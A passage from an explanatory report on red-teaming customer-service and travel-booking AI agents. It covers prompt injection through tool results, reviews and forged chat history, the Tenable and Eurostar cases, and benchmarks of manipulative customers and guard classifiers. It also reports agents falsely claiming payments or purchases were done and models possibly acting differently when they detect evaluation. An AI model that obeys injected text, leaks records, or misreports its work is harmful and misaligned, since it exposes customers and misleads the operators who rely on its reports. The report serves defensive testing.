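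The criticism of the design is sound whatever Zenity's motives are. A classifier makes a successful injection less likely, but it doesn't reduce the number of records the agent can access. Zenity Labs advises deployers to specify which email addresses can start an agent. That works for an internal assistant, but a support inbox has to accept email from strangers.

Narrower permissions suit a support agent better. After the identity check in the electricity simulation, the tools use the verified account and ignore any account number the model supplies. A caller who persuades the agent to look up a neighbour's bill still can't see it, because the tool can open only the caller's own account. The replica could do the same with a look-up tool that returns only the verified sender's record and an email tool that can send only to the address in that record.

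Permission to change data needs the same treatment. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a demonstration travel agent built on Copilot Studio that cut a price from $1,000 to $0 after a chat message. Customers don't need to edit prices, so the tool did not need to accept a new one.

### Nothing checks the step between model and tools

If the application passes on tool calls and their results without checking them, a false detail in a result can become a real action.

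Suppose an employee asks an agent to email an account summary to the account's owner, but an outsider has put a note in the customer record that gives a different address for such summaries. The agent sends the summary to that address. The employee authorised an email but left the agent to find the address.

Dingeto and Leeney (2026), both of StackOne Technologies, tested agents on 215 scenarios of this kind in *AgentRedBench*. The agents used imitations of 24 business services, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and the support platforms Zendesk and Intercom. The user made a legitimate request, and the attacker controlled only some of the text the services returned. In most scenarios, the attacker wanted the agent to pass on a malicious link, send something to the wrong recipient, or include the attacker's words in a message to the right recipient.

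A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote a new attack for every run and had up to five attempts, revising it after each failure. The agents ran on eight models. Without a defence, attacks succeeded at least partly in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model, and in 81% against Gemini 3 Flash, the least resistant. Against the three GPT-5.4 models, the rate was between 64% and 73%.

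These rates are upper bounds because Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept only those in which an attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 had worked at least partly. That selection also makes it harder to compare models. They attribute the gap between Haiku (79.5%) and Sonnet (32.1%), both made by Anthropic, mainly to safety training, but choosing scenarios that had already worked against Haiku is bound to make it look more vulnerable.

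Their defence, AgentRedGuard, is a small text classifier that inspects each tool result before the model reads it. They tested it on three of the models, using only the scenarios in which an attack had already succeeded against each model.

| Agent's model | Attack success without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.1% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.9% | 10.9% |

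The guard adds only about 39 milliseconds per tool result on an ordinary processor. It raised no false alarms on 110 realistic harmless results and one on 404 artificial ones. However, zero false alarms in 110 results is still compatible with an actual rate of up to 2.7%. At that rate, a support desk whose agent reads 10,000 tool results a day could lose about 270 harmless ones.

Real attackers would probably get past the guard more often than the table suggests. The comparison replayed the same attacks with the guard off and on, so the attacking model could not reword them to avoid detection. The guard recognises phrases that recur in such attacks. It caught 99% of attacks by the two models whose attacks it had trained on, but 86% and 90% of attacks by two others. It still did far better than the four existing open-source guards in the comparison, the best of which caught about 10% of attacks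 and wrongly flagged 14% of the realistic harmless results.

Two other types of attack succeeded in only 0–2% of cases across all models. They tried to make the agent change an extra field or use an extra tool even though the user had explicitly forbidden it, for example by asking the agent to update only a ticket's description. Few customers would think to add such limits, but a deployer can build them into the tool, so that it changes only the description.

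A stricter system prompt is a poor substitute for such limits. Kaya and colleagues gave the chatbot in their simulated water-bottle shop a tool that alerts staff when a visitor mentions certain topics. The attacker tried to make the chatbot post a malicious link in a company-wide channel. The table shows averages across eleven models from 2024 and 2025 for attacks that used forged chatbot replies.

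| Attacker's aim | Loosest system prompt | Strictest system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Make the chatbot write computer code | 59% | 15% |
| Make it misuse the alert tool | 48% | 71% |

The strictest prompt explicitly banned coding, which explains the first row, but it did nothing to protect the tool. Even attacks typed as ordinary messages misused the tool in 37% of attempts with either prompt. When the researchers added warnings against manipulation to the tool's own instructions, attack success fell by 40–75%. Restrictions in the tool's code could do more. If the deployer hard-codes the channel and lets the model choose only from a list of topics, the model cannot send a link to the whole company.

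### The agent trusts outside text in its knowledge base

Copying a shop's web pages into its chatbot's knowledge base is an easy way to give the chatbot product information. If those pages include customer reviews, anyone who can post a review can add text to the knowledge base. An injection placed there affects honest customers, like the planted forum post in the airline example, and lasts longer than one typed into the chat.

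Kaya and colleagues set up all 17 plugins on their own test site and found that 15 copied outsiders' text along with the owner's. Seven plugins then gave the copied text to the model as system messages, which are meant for the owner's instructions, so a review could have the same authority as the shop's own rules.

To see whether live chatbots were already exposed, the team randomly selected 100 online shops that had a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed customer reviews. The team asked those 36 chatbots about existing reviews, without planting any text, and 13 gave specific details from them. This shows that outsiders' text reaches those 13 chatbots, but it doesn't show that anyone had attacked them. The true number may be higher, because the team asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots declined to discuss other customers.

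The table gives the share of plugins or shops with each flaw in the study.

| Flaw | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin copies outsiders' text from the website | 15 of 17 plugins | 88% |
| Plugin accepts a forged conversation history | 8 of 17 plugins | 47% |
| Plugin presents retrieved text as system messages | 7 of 17 plugins | 41% |
| Plugin shows the system prompt in plain text | 4 of 17 plugins | 24% |
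| Plugin exposes the owner's access key for the model | 1 of 17 plugins | 6% |
| Live chatbot already draws on customer reviews | 13 of 100 shops | 13% |

The way a plugin labels retrieved text can strongly affect whether an attack hidden in that text succeeds. In the simulated shop, a planted review tried to make the chatbot advertise a competitor to customers who asked about a water bottle. With the loosest prompt, the attack succeeded in 41% of attempts when the plugin added the retrieved text to the system prompt, and in 13% when the plugin labelled it as the output of a tool. For Claude Sonnet 4, it succeeded in 9 out of 10 attempts without the tool label and 1 out of 10 with it. The correct label prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, at no extra cost, although labels do not create a hard boundary, as the discussion of prompt injection explained.

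A deployer can also keep reviews out of the knowledge base. Kaya and colleagues built a tool that finds the parts of a web page written by customers. In a test on three pages from each of ten real shops, it made one mistake and cost about five cents per page. Leaving out every review may remove the only place where a customer can learn that a bottle leaks. A shop that wants to use reviews can still label them as tool output. The team told the makers of the two most popular plugins about the risk from outside text, but neither had acted by the time the study appeared.

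Text from customers can also reach a company's internal agents. *Pwn the Enterprise* describes a demonstration in which an outsider submits support cases through a public web form. When a sales representative later asks Salesforce's assistant, Einstein, about open cases, the planted text makes it replace the email addresses of the company's contacts, so that the attacker receives mail meant for them. Salesforce replied that its engineers already knew of the problem and were working on it, but gave no date for a fix. A company that tests only its customer-facing chatbot would miss this attack.

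### The agent promises what policy does not allow

A customer can sometimes talk an agent into a concession without forging anything. For *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) wrote 100 messages, across ten kinds of service, in which customers sought something they were not entitled to, such as an improper refund. Five models each gave a single reply, without tools, and two LLM judges decided whether the reply made the concession. Adjusted for differences between services and judges, the attacks' success rate was 6.5% on Claude Opus 4.1 and 26.5% on DeepSeek v3.2.

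Attack success depended more on the type of service than on the model. Attacks rarely succeeded on the simulated healthcare portal or second-hand marketplace (2–6%), but they worked about 56% of the time on airline support. Each service received an average of only ten messages, so this ranking could reflect the particular messages as much as the service. The tests also covered only single replies, which provide little evidence about what happens when a customer persists.

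Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested persistence more fairly, using a simulated retail agent that had tools to carry out what it agreed to. The policy given to the agent explicitly forbade every action the attackers wanted, but the failure rate still ranged from 28% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 48% with Mistral Large 3. As explained earlier, not all of these failures were successful attacks. The attackers' strategy mattered, as Opus failed in only 12% of conversations when the simulated customer had the same goal but no prepared story or tactics.

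Forgetting the rules apparently did not cause the agents' failures. In conversations where an honest request came before the attack, the researchers sent two of the models the full policy again just before the attack began. The failure rate was 51.3% with the reminder and 50.4% without it.

Agents also claim to have done things they have not done. In the electricity simulation, the simulated caller considered the problem solved on 2,072 calls, but the agent had failed at least one requirement on 1,122 of them (54%). The caller could hear the agent say that the payment was recorded but could not see whether the system had recorded the right amount. A company that judges its agent by asking callers whether they are satisfied would count many of these failures as successes.

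A check on the agent's tools can block a forbidden refund, but it can't stop the agent from promising one, and Air Canada had to pay a customer because of such a promise. One fix is to have ordinary software word the offers instead of the model. The software can work out whether the customer qualifies and for how much, and the chat window can show the result as a fixed confirmation with a reference number. Customers would then learn to trust the confirmation over the conversation, and they would know that nothing had happened if they didn't get one. The agent can still say something false, so the deployer has to test for that separately.

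### Better models and enforced permissions

Choosing a better model helps. Against the same attackers, Claude Opus 4.8 failed just over half as often as Mistral Large 3. In Dingeto and Leeney's test, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded about half as often as attacks on the next most resistant model. The voice agents at the simulated bank mostly refused callers who tried to skip the identity check. Several of these models already have successors, which may do better.

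But newer or more capable models are sometimes less safe. In Zhang's test, GPT-5 gave in more often than the older GPT-4o (22.5% against 8.5%). In the water-bottle shop, some of the more advanced models were the most likely to follow instructions in a planted review that had become part of the system prompt. Kaya and colleagues suggest that this is because these models are better at following instructions from any source.

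An attacker who keeps trying can still succeed against a model that rarely fails, but repeated attempts do not help against a tool that can open only the verified customer's account. The deployer should therefore use software to limit whose records the agent can read, where it can send them, which fields it can change and how much money it can pay out.

However, some rules, like the one on bereavement fares, depend on facts that software cannot check. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues added coded checks before each tool call, the failure rate of Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 28% to 27%. The checks had access to the database and the proposed action but not the conversation, and blocking an action doesn't help a customer when the agent has failed to complete a permitted request.

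Deployers can reduce this problem by keeping records that software can check against customers' claims. For example, if supervisors enter refund approvals in the order system, the refund tool can look for one, and the model doesn't have to judge whether to believe a customer who says a supervisor approved the refund. No database shows whether a vase arrived broken, so for claims like that the shop has to either accept the customer's word up to a fixed amount or ask an employee to decide.

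## What have tests of travel-planning and booking agents found?

Public tests of travel applications have covered a rail operator's live chatbot, staging copies of an airport's chatbot, a demonstration booking agent and several simulated airlines. The rail operator's chatbot accepted conversation history that a visitor had altered. The demonstration agent gave out card numbers and cut a trip's price to zero. Agents at the simulated airlines broke fare rules for manipulative customers, though a newer model did so less often. None of these tests targeted a live agent that can change a real booking.

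### What sets travel apart

An airline can change a fare within minutes and a government can change a visa rule overnight, whereas a shop's returns period may stay the same for years. A chatbot's answer that was correct when the deployer wrote the help page may therefore be out of date by the time a traveller relies on it. Someone who reads that she needs no transit visa may not discover the error until she reaches the check-in desk, shortly before the flight closes. In the Air Canada case, the customer had already flown when the airline refused his refund.

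Airline rules are also hard to turn into software checks. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) divides the 167-line policy of the simulated airline in τ²-Bench into 43 requirements, according to what a check would have to examine.

| What the check must examine | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the proposed booking or change | 14 | The number of passengers is within the limit |
| The conversation or an earlier look-up | 27 | The customer has explicitly agreed to the change |
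| The order of the steps | 2 | Compensation for a delay comes only after a change or cancellation |

A check based only on the agent's tool call therefore covers about a third of the policy. Checking the rest requires knowing what the customer said or what the booking record contains.

Bookings contain names, travel dates, payment details and often passport numbers, so a leak can lead to fraud or help a stalker find out where someone will be. AI travel agents also read text from companies that want to sell something. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a hotel description with hidden instructions to book the expensive suite when the customer wanted a simple room, or to copy her personal data into the booking's comments field. Customers want the agent to compare hotel descriptions, so it can't avoid this risk by ignoring them.

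### Advising and booking

An application that only gives advice does harm when a traveller acts on a wrong answer. An agent that makes bookings can also spend the traveller's money, cancel their seat or show their record to a stranger. The Changi Airport and Eurostar chatbots give advice, while Tenable's demonstration agent and the simulated airlines' agents make bookings.

Some customers now use their own AI agents to book travel. In November 2026, United Airlines announced that it would block AI agents from buying flights or managing reservations for customers (Smalley, 2026, *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*). United warned that customers who share their passwords with an agent risk leaks, unintended purchases and the loss of their air miles. It also said that a human has to confirm at check-in that the bags contain no banned substances. Smalley also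 reports that airlines and banks find it increasingly hard to tell customers from their AI assistants. An airline that tests its own booking agent should therefore include cases in which another AI agent acts for the customer.

### Changi Airport's AskMax

AskMax runs on the airport's website and app and answers questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. It filters each question, retrieves airport information, writes an answer and reviews it before showing it. Two firms tested AskMax in 2025 in Singapore's assurance pilot. Travellers were already using it by then, but both firms tested staging copies.

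PRISM Eval, from Paris, tested for harmful content. Its automated tool writes an attack, then uses the reply to refine the next one. It sent about 27,000 adversarial prompts in six risk areas: disinformation, social engineering, hate and discrimination, illegal activities and contraband, exploitation and abuse, and violence. An LLM judge scored each reply from −2 (complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful help). Only scores of 3 or more counted as failures, so a reply with some harmful help could still pass.

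Those six areas could be used to test almost any public chatbot, and PRISM Eval's test excluded factual accuracy. Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, tested accuracy by simulating ordinary travellers in about 100 conversations on each topic in the airport's knowledge base. One LLM judge split AskMax's replies into separate claims and compared each with the knowledge base. Two other automated judges looked for toxic language and for refusals of questions that AskMax should have answered.

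This method catches invented facts but not outdated ones. The judge relied on the same snapshot of the knowledge base as AskMax. If an airline had moved to another terminal the day after the snapshot, AskMax could have sent passengers to the wrong terminal and the judge would have passed the answer. To catch that error, testers would have to compare the answers with a separate, current source, such as the day's departure list.

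The AI Verify Foundation published no failure rates from either test. In Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025), Joe Chiu, a vice president at the airport company, said that the simulations helped identify "previously overlooked or under tested cases" and that the report highlighted areas needing improvement. The testers also changed their priorities midway because they saw recurring patterns in the simulated conversations. The ordinary travellers evidently revealed something the planners had not expected, but neither the foundation nor the vendor says what.

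PRISM Eval had designed its tool mainly for bare models, and the foundation concludes that tests of a complete chatbot need more attacks specific to the application. The testers also had no accepted standard for how robust a public chatbot should be. PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps it needed to obtain a bad answer, which can hide the easiest attacks. If half of the successful attacks take two steps and the other half take 20, the average is 11, even though an impatient user could carry out the two-step attacks.

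The amount of work was manageable for a large company. The airport's staff and PRISM Eval each spent about 50 hours on the adversarial test, and the chatbot's developer needed about a week to connect the two systems. Guardrails AI adjusted its judges three or four times before their verdicts matched the airport's criteria.

### Tenable's demonstration travel agent

The security company Tenable used Copilot Studio to build the demonstration travel agent mentioned in the previous section, and filled it with invented customers and card numbers. Tenable did not test any live travel company. The agent could create, fetch and update reservations, and it had a price list for extras such as a spa day.

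Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data* reports that the agent's instructions strictly required it to verify a customer's identity before disclosing or changing anything. Tenable also gave the agent a tool that fetches a single reservation rather than several, so that each customer would see only one.

The agent at first refused to list its tools, but it complied when the testers made the same request look like part of its own instructions. When they then asked for several reservations by number, the agent ran the single-reservation tool once for each number and returned all the records in one message, including other customers' card details. To cut the price from $1,000 to $0, the agent used the tool meant for changing dates and guest numbers, which could also change the price.

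The written identity rule failed because nothing outside the model enforced it. According to Tenable, the agent's tool needed only a reservation number, so it could not check who was asking. The single-reservation tool limited the number of records per call, but not the number of calls. A stranger could also guess valid numbers, since the testers got records just by asking for numbers 23 to 25.

Tenable mostly blames this problem on the permissions that the agent's builder chose, though Ynetnews calls it a critical vulnerability in Copilot Studio. An agent with the same tools on another platform would have the same problem. Tenable advises builders to keep sensitive data separate from the data the agent needs, and to let the agent change only specific fields. For a travel company, that would mean keeping card numbers out of the reservation table and making the price read-only. The look-up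 tool also needs to be limited to the verified customer's bookings, as described in the previous section.

Tenable sells security products for AI, and it does not report how many attempts it made or how many failed. A travel company whose payment system calculates the price separately would still charge $1,000 for the trip that Tenable booked for free, whatever the agent wrote in the reservation.

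### Eurostar's live chatbot

Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, found flaws in a chatbot that customers were using on the website of Eurostar, which runs trains through the Channel Tunnel. The chatbot answered general questions. Ross Donald of Pen Test Partners tested it without a commission from Eurostar, under the company's vulnerability disclosure programme, which invites outsiders to report flaws.

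Willing (2025), in *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, reports that a customer's browser sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server with each new message. A guardrail checked the new message and attached a digital signature if it was acceptable. But the server verified the signature only on the latest message, so a visitor could rewrite everything before it and end with a harmless question. The model then received text that the guardrail had never checked. Kaya and colleagues found a similar flaw in several of the chatbot plugins described in the previous section.

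Donald reported four related flaws, and for each of them the proven effect was smaller than the possible one.

| Flaw | What Donald demonstrated | What he did not demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| The server checked only the latest message | He could get forbidden text past the guardrail | An action that a customer had no right to take |
| The model revealed internal details | He obtained the system prompt and the model's name | Access to customer data |
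| The chat window displayed web code from the model without cleaning it | Harmless code worked in his own window | Code that ran in another customer's window |
| The server did not properly check conversation and message numbers | It accepted simple made-up values | Access to another customer's conversation |

In *eurostar chatbot analysis*, mldangelo, a developer of the red-teaming tool Promptfoo, argues that most of the Eurostar findings are not vulnerabilities, because a vulnerability must let someone cross a security boundary and do demonstrable harm. Getting past the guardrail of a chatbot with no tools only produces different text, mldangelo adds, and some AI companies publish their system prompts anyway. mldangelo accepts that Eurostar needed to stop displaying unsanitized code, but rates the flaw as minor because Donald showed it only in his own browser.

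That is a fair assessment of the harm at the time, and Donald wrote that the issues were not desperately serious. He worried mainly about what would happen if Eurostar later gave the chatbot access to personal data or accounts. A customer could then rewrite the chat history so that the chatbot appeared to have already checked her identity. If the booking tools did not check it again, she might get into someone else's reservation. So Eurostar had good reason to fix the flaw before adding any tools.

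The two companies also fell out over how Eurostar handled the report. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* says Pen Test Partners emailed its findings on 11 June 2025 and wrote again on 18 June, but got no answer. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* says the firm reached Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn on 7 July. He told it to use the disclosure programme, which it had already done. Eurostar then said it had no record of the report. It had outsourced the programme in the meantime, and Donald wondered how many other reports had been lost in the process.

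According to Pen Test Partners, a Eurostar security executive also suggested that the security firm's continued attempts to raise the matter could be blackmail. Donald replied that blackmail requires a threat and that he had made none.

Eurostar later acknowledged overlooking the first email, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025). The company told City AM that the chatbot was experimental and had no access to other systems, and that no sensitive customer data was at risk because a login protects all of it. It also said it had promptly addressed any issues found during early testing, and that it uses outside ethical hackers.

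Donald obtained no customer data, which is consistent with Eurostar's statement about it. Eurostar's claim of promptness is harder to reconcile with a month of silence. Willing reports that Pen Test Partners confirmed the repairs before publishing its findings in December, but Donald wrote that he did not know whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

### Manipulative customers at a simulated airline

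In a simulation, a tester can repeat an attack many times without risking anyone's booking. Nakash and colleagues did this in the IBM test described earlier, sending dishonest customers to a simulated airline to compare different kinds of manipulation.

Nakash and colleagues found their 20 forbidden requests by first running an agent that had no policy and did whatever customers asked. Where its actions differed from the correct ones, they checked by hand whether it had broken a rule, for example by cancelling a non-refundable ticket. The attack used four programs. One picked out the relevant rules, another invented a false story, a third listed true facts to leave out, and the last held the conversation.

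Each attack ran four times. The table gives the results against an agent running on GPT-4o.

| The simulated customer's approach | Success per attempt | Success at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Planned deception based on the policy | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Emotional pressure | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Typed prompt injection | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| Repeated insistence | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| Plain request | 42.5% | 60.0% |
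| A well-known jailbreak text | 35.0% | 50.0% |

The well-known jailbreak succeeded less often than simply asking. Nakash and colleagues observed that attacks usually failed once the agent recognised bad intent, and the jailbreak makes that intent obvious. A red team that tried only famous jailbreaks would have thought the agent twice as safe as it was against a customer with a plausible story. The invented story was the most important part of the attack. Removing the program that wrote it cut the success rate from 70% to 47%, while removing the list of facts to avoid cut it only to 67.5%, a difference of two conversations out of 80.

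For customers who try fewer than four times, the study estimates the chance of at least one success from the four runs:

chance of success in k tries = 1 − C(4 − c, k) ÷ C(4, k)

Here c is how many of the four runs succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an attack worked in two of its four runs, a customer who tries twice has a 1 − 1/6, or about 83%, chance of succeeding at least once. This matters to travel companies because a customer can often close the chat and start again.

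Repeating the relevant rules to the agent before each reply made attacks less successful. But the planned attacks still succeeded in at least one of four attempts on more than 80% of the requests, averaged over five models.

### Newer models and external checks

Kang, Yu and Hwang ran the same 20 attack tasks, again four times each, against GPT 5.4, a newer model that OpenAI released in March 2026. The attacks succeeded in 20% of conversations, down from 70%. The drop is large, but it does not measure the agent's improvement exactly, because the result also depends on which model plays the attacker.

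They also tested two external checkers, each using a second language model. PolicyGuard reads the conversation and checks every proposed change before it takes effect. It reduced the attack success rate to 12.5%. PolicyGuide turns the airline's policy into a map of required steps and gives the agent the next one. With PolicyGuide, 8.7% of attacks succeeded. The difference is only about three conversations out of 80, so it could be due to chance.

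PolicyGuide also stops only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that immediately tries again can make the change. It costs about $0.40 per airline conversation and makes a simulated conversation last almost six times as long, a delay customers would notice.

Honest customers fared worse than the attack results suggest. In the ordinary version of the simulation, customers do not plan to deceive the agent. Some ask for things the policy forbids, and others ask for changes it allows. The table shows how often three models, without a checker, handled a task correctly in all four attempts.

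| Agent's model | Forbidden requests | Permitted changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 75.0% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.8% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 23.1% |

Even the best of the three succeeded every time on only half of the permitted changes. With PolicyGuard, GPT 5.4 handled all the forbidden requests correctly, but its score on permitted changes did not improve. An airline that looked only at attack success would approve that agent, and its passengers would struggle to change their flights. PolicyGuide raised GPT 5.4's score on permitted changes, but only to 34.6%.

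Less precise results for other models and services suggest that travel deserves particular attention. In Zhang's test of single replies, about 28% of attacks on a hotel front desk succeeded, a rate second only to that for airline support. A bank, a car dealer and a shopping hotline came next, at 13–17%.

*Risky-Bench* (2026) includes 250 attacks on a simulated online travel agency, alongside attacks on delivery and in-store services. Attack success rates can vary considerably with the model that simulates the customer. One type of attack succeeded against Qwen-Plus in 66% of cases when GPT-4.1 played the customer and in 41% when Claude Opus 4.6 did. For the same attack, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest success rate of seven models with GPT-4.1 as the customer, but the third lowest with Claude Opus 4.6. *Risky-Bench* calls the fluctuations minor, but they could change which of those models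 an airline chooses.

### Training a program to find broken rules

Twenty fixed requests can reveal only a few of an airline agent's weak points. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model as a tester to look for others. The agent worked in a simulated flight-booking service with 643 flights, eight tools and 20 rules, such as quoting prices only in US dollars and getting confirmation before any change. The tester saw only the chat, as a customer would, and did not know the rules. During training, software checked the whole conversation, including the agent's hidden tool calls, and rewarded the tester for each rule the agent broke.

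The reward discourages the tester from getting the agent to break the same rule repeatedly. Each rule has a severity between 0.5 and 4. The tester earns that many points the first time the agent breaks the rule in a conversation, half as many the second time and none after that. The tester also loses points for messages that no real customer would write, such as false claims to have access to the airline's systems.

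In 50 new conversations, the best trained tester got the agent to break 12 of the 20 rules at least once. A larger model without that training got it to break seven. These counts relied partly on an LLM judge, but when Mishra and colleagues rescored the conversations using only fixed scoring rules, the trained testers still found breaches of 55% of the rules, compared with 5% for a fixed set of scripted conversations. The agent ran on a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B, so a stronger agent would probably break fewer rules.

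The number of rules broken is more informative than the number of breaches. About four fifths of the breaches that the best tester found concerned three rules, which required the agent to mention premium options, suggest a return trip and get explicit confirmation. A passenger loses little if the agent forgets to offer her a more expensive seat, but she may lose a lot if it charges her card without asking. An airline that counted all breaches equally could halve its total by making the agent mention premium options more reliably.

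### What each kind of test can establish

Testing a live booking agent gives the most direct evidence of whether a stranger can get a passenger's card number from it, because the test uses the same software and settings as customers do. But a responsible tester has to stop before opening a real passenger's record. Donald found that Eurostar's server accepted made-up conversation numbers. He did not try to read anyone else's conversation, so he could not tell whether the flaw exposed customers.

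Tenable could follow a leak to the end because its card numbers were invented. Its demonstration shows that an agent with those permissions can reveal a stranger's data despite written instructions not to. Tenable chose the permissions itself, so the demonstration doesn't show how many travel companies have given their agents the same ones. It is still a reason for the airline to inspect its own look-up tool, which would take much less time than a red-team test.

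Simulations let testers measure rates and change one thing at a time, such as the model or the checker. The rates apply to the chosen tasks. For example, the 20% for GPT 5.4 is the success rate of prepared attacks on forbidden requests, but most airline customers ask for something they are allowed to have. Like a mock tool, the simulated booking system may also accept a change that the airline's real system would block.

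A staging copy like the ones used for AskMax runs the airline's real software with invented passengers. The airline could create two such passengers, log in as one and try every route to the other's card number, continuing past the point where Donald had to stop. The result would apply to the live agent only if both versions had the same tools and permissions.

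## How does testing a live system differ from testing a development copy?

In a copy of the booking agent, testers can cancel every booking without hurting anyone, but they will miss failures whose causes exist only in the live system. An airline needs both kinds of test and should run most of its attacks in the copy. An early development copy may have no working tools, so the closest comparison is between the live system and a staging copy.

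In Singapore's assurance pilot, almost all the applications were already live, but testers often had limited access to them. Ten testers used their own platforms, according to the AI Verify Foundation. These platforms were difficult to install inside the deployer's network in the short time available, so the testers depended on the deployer to open the application to outside access or share anonymised data. In at least two cases, the deployer gave the tester access to a staging environment. These counts don't show how many tests were run on a live application, because a tester's platform can send messages to either a live application or a copy.

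### Settings and connected tools

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency advises government bodies to make the staging environment mirror production in its configurations, libraries and dependencies. Even a small difference can make a test of the booking agent misleading. Engineers may have relaxed a filter in the copy because it kept blocking their own messages, so an attack that works there would fail on the live system. A newer filter on the copy than on the live system is worse, because the airline may then approve an agent that customers can manipulate. Before running any attacks, someone should compare the two versions' models, system prompts, filter settings and tool permissions.

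A development copy can also be stricter than the live system. Travelport, which connects travel agencies with airlines and hotels, checks the format of every request in its pre-production system. Its *Testing Best Practices* warns that in production, a request with a missing value leads to null errors instead. If an AI booking agent omits a passenger's date of birth, the copy may return a clear rejection, and the agent can ask for the date. The live system's null error gives the agent much less information, and the agent might wrongly tell the passenger that she has a seat.

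An airline's booking agent uses many services that other companies run and the airline can't copy. Duffel, which sells software for booking flights, has a test mode that connects to airlines' own test systems. These may be down for maintenance, or other developers may have used up the seats. Duffel therefore invented an airline for testing, which is more reliable but has unrealistic schedules and prices. Testers could use it to check that the agent asks for confirmation before booking, but not that it notices an impossible connection in a real timetable.

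Failures between systems are especially hard to reproduce in a development copy. Moving a real passenger to a Saturday flight may also change her seat, baggage, loyalty points and the amount charged to her card. If the flight change succeeds but the payment fails, she may arrive at the airport with an unpaid booking. A mock payment service that always reports success would not reveal this failure.

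Some development copies connect to the live system in ways testers might not expect. In two of the test environments of Amadeus Discover, which supplies tours and activities, search results contain links to real booking websites, according to Amadeus Discover's *Environments*. An agent that can open links could follow them out of the test environment. Booking.com's developer page *Demand API sandbox* states that the same access keys work in its test environment and in production. If an attack on the copy exposes such a key, the attacker can use it on the live service. Duffel issues separate test keys that open only test data, which is much safer when testers are trying to trick an agent.

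### Real and invented data

Thirteen of the 17 participants in Singapore's pilot found getting suitable test data a major challenge, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Testers could not use live production data during the pilot. Changi General Hospital had historical patient records for testing its report summariser, but people still had to annotate some of them before a program could score the answers. Deciding what to test and how took so long that most testers ran only a few hundred cases.

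Invented data is usually tidier than real data. Made-up passengers may include no infants without a seat, no surnames that the booking system has cut short, and no couples who have separated since they booked. The agent may handle all of them correctly and then fail a real passenger on the identity check because her ticket shows only half of her name.

Copies of real data go out of date. Travelport refreshes the test versions of two of its booking systems about every two months and that of a third system about every week, and each refresh deletes the testers' bookings. In July 2026, Amadeus' *Free test data collection of Self-Service APIs* offered cached fares for testing and a list of airport routes dated November 2021. With such data, an airline can test whether its AI agent reads a fare correctly, but not whether it quotes today's fare.

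A development copy can miss errors caused by old help pages. Engineers often load a clean selection of pages into the copy, while the live website still contains, for example, a three-year-old baggage page that the agent's search can find. Testers can look for these errors on the live system by asking ordinary questions and comparing the answers with the current fare records. This is one of the safest live tests because it changes nothing and needs no personal data.

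Invented data may change how the model behaves. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three expert workshops for NIST. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* notes that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in real use. Travelport asks testers to put the name of its booking system inside the passenger's surname, which helps airline staff recognise the booking but could also reveal the test to the model. The airline could instead put the marker in a field that staff can see but the agent's look-up tool does not return.

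### Effects that nobody can undo

Cancelling a test booking does not always undo its effects. Travelport warns that if a tester books a cheap seat and cancels it, the airline may put the seat back on sale at a higher fare, so a real passenger loses the lower price. A refund paid to the wrong card may take weeks to recover, and nobody can recall one passenger's itinerary once it has been emailed to another.

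Attacks that could harm real customers belong in a development copy. There, testers can try to make an airline's agent cancel every booking on a flight, or ask it for a thousand reservations by number to see how many strangers' records it returns. They should also keep planted text there, because a malicious review on the airline's real website could mislead customers for as long as it stayed up, and the testers would not know whom it had reached.

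The copy must not contain real people's records either. If the airline fills it from the live booking system, a data theft in staging exposes the same passengers as one in production. Engineers also need to disconnect the email service or send all messages to a test inbox, because a copied customer list includes working addresses.

An intermediate option is to run the live agent with its write tools in dry-run mode, which records each proposed change without carrying it out. The agent still uses the real prompt, help pages and fare records. Testers can see that it tried to move a non-changeable ticket, but they won't learn whether the booking system would have refused. They still need to limit the look-up tool to test accounts, because reading a stranger's booking does harm even if nothing changes.

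### Traffic, fraud checks and other customers

A development copy often allows less traffic than the live system. In July 2026, Amadeus limited its test environment to 10 transactions a second and its production environment to 40. If a strike grounded an airline's flights and the airline's booking agent made 30 requests a second, the test environment would reject two thirds of them, while production would accept them all. Simulating the strike in the copy would therefore reveal failures that customers would not experience at that level of traffic. A low-traffic test in either environment would not show what happens above 40 requests a second.

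*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how a live agent failed under load. About 25 editors and reporters at Fortune used Vendo, an agent built by the startup Andon Labs, to get supplies for a conference. The agent refused requests for firearms and rejected an order backed by a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But when it had dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time.

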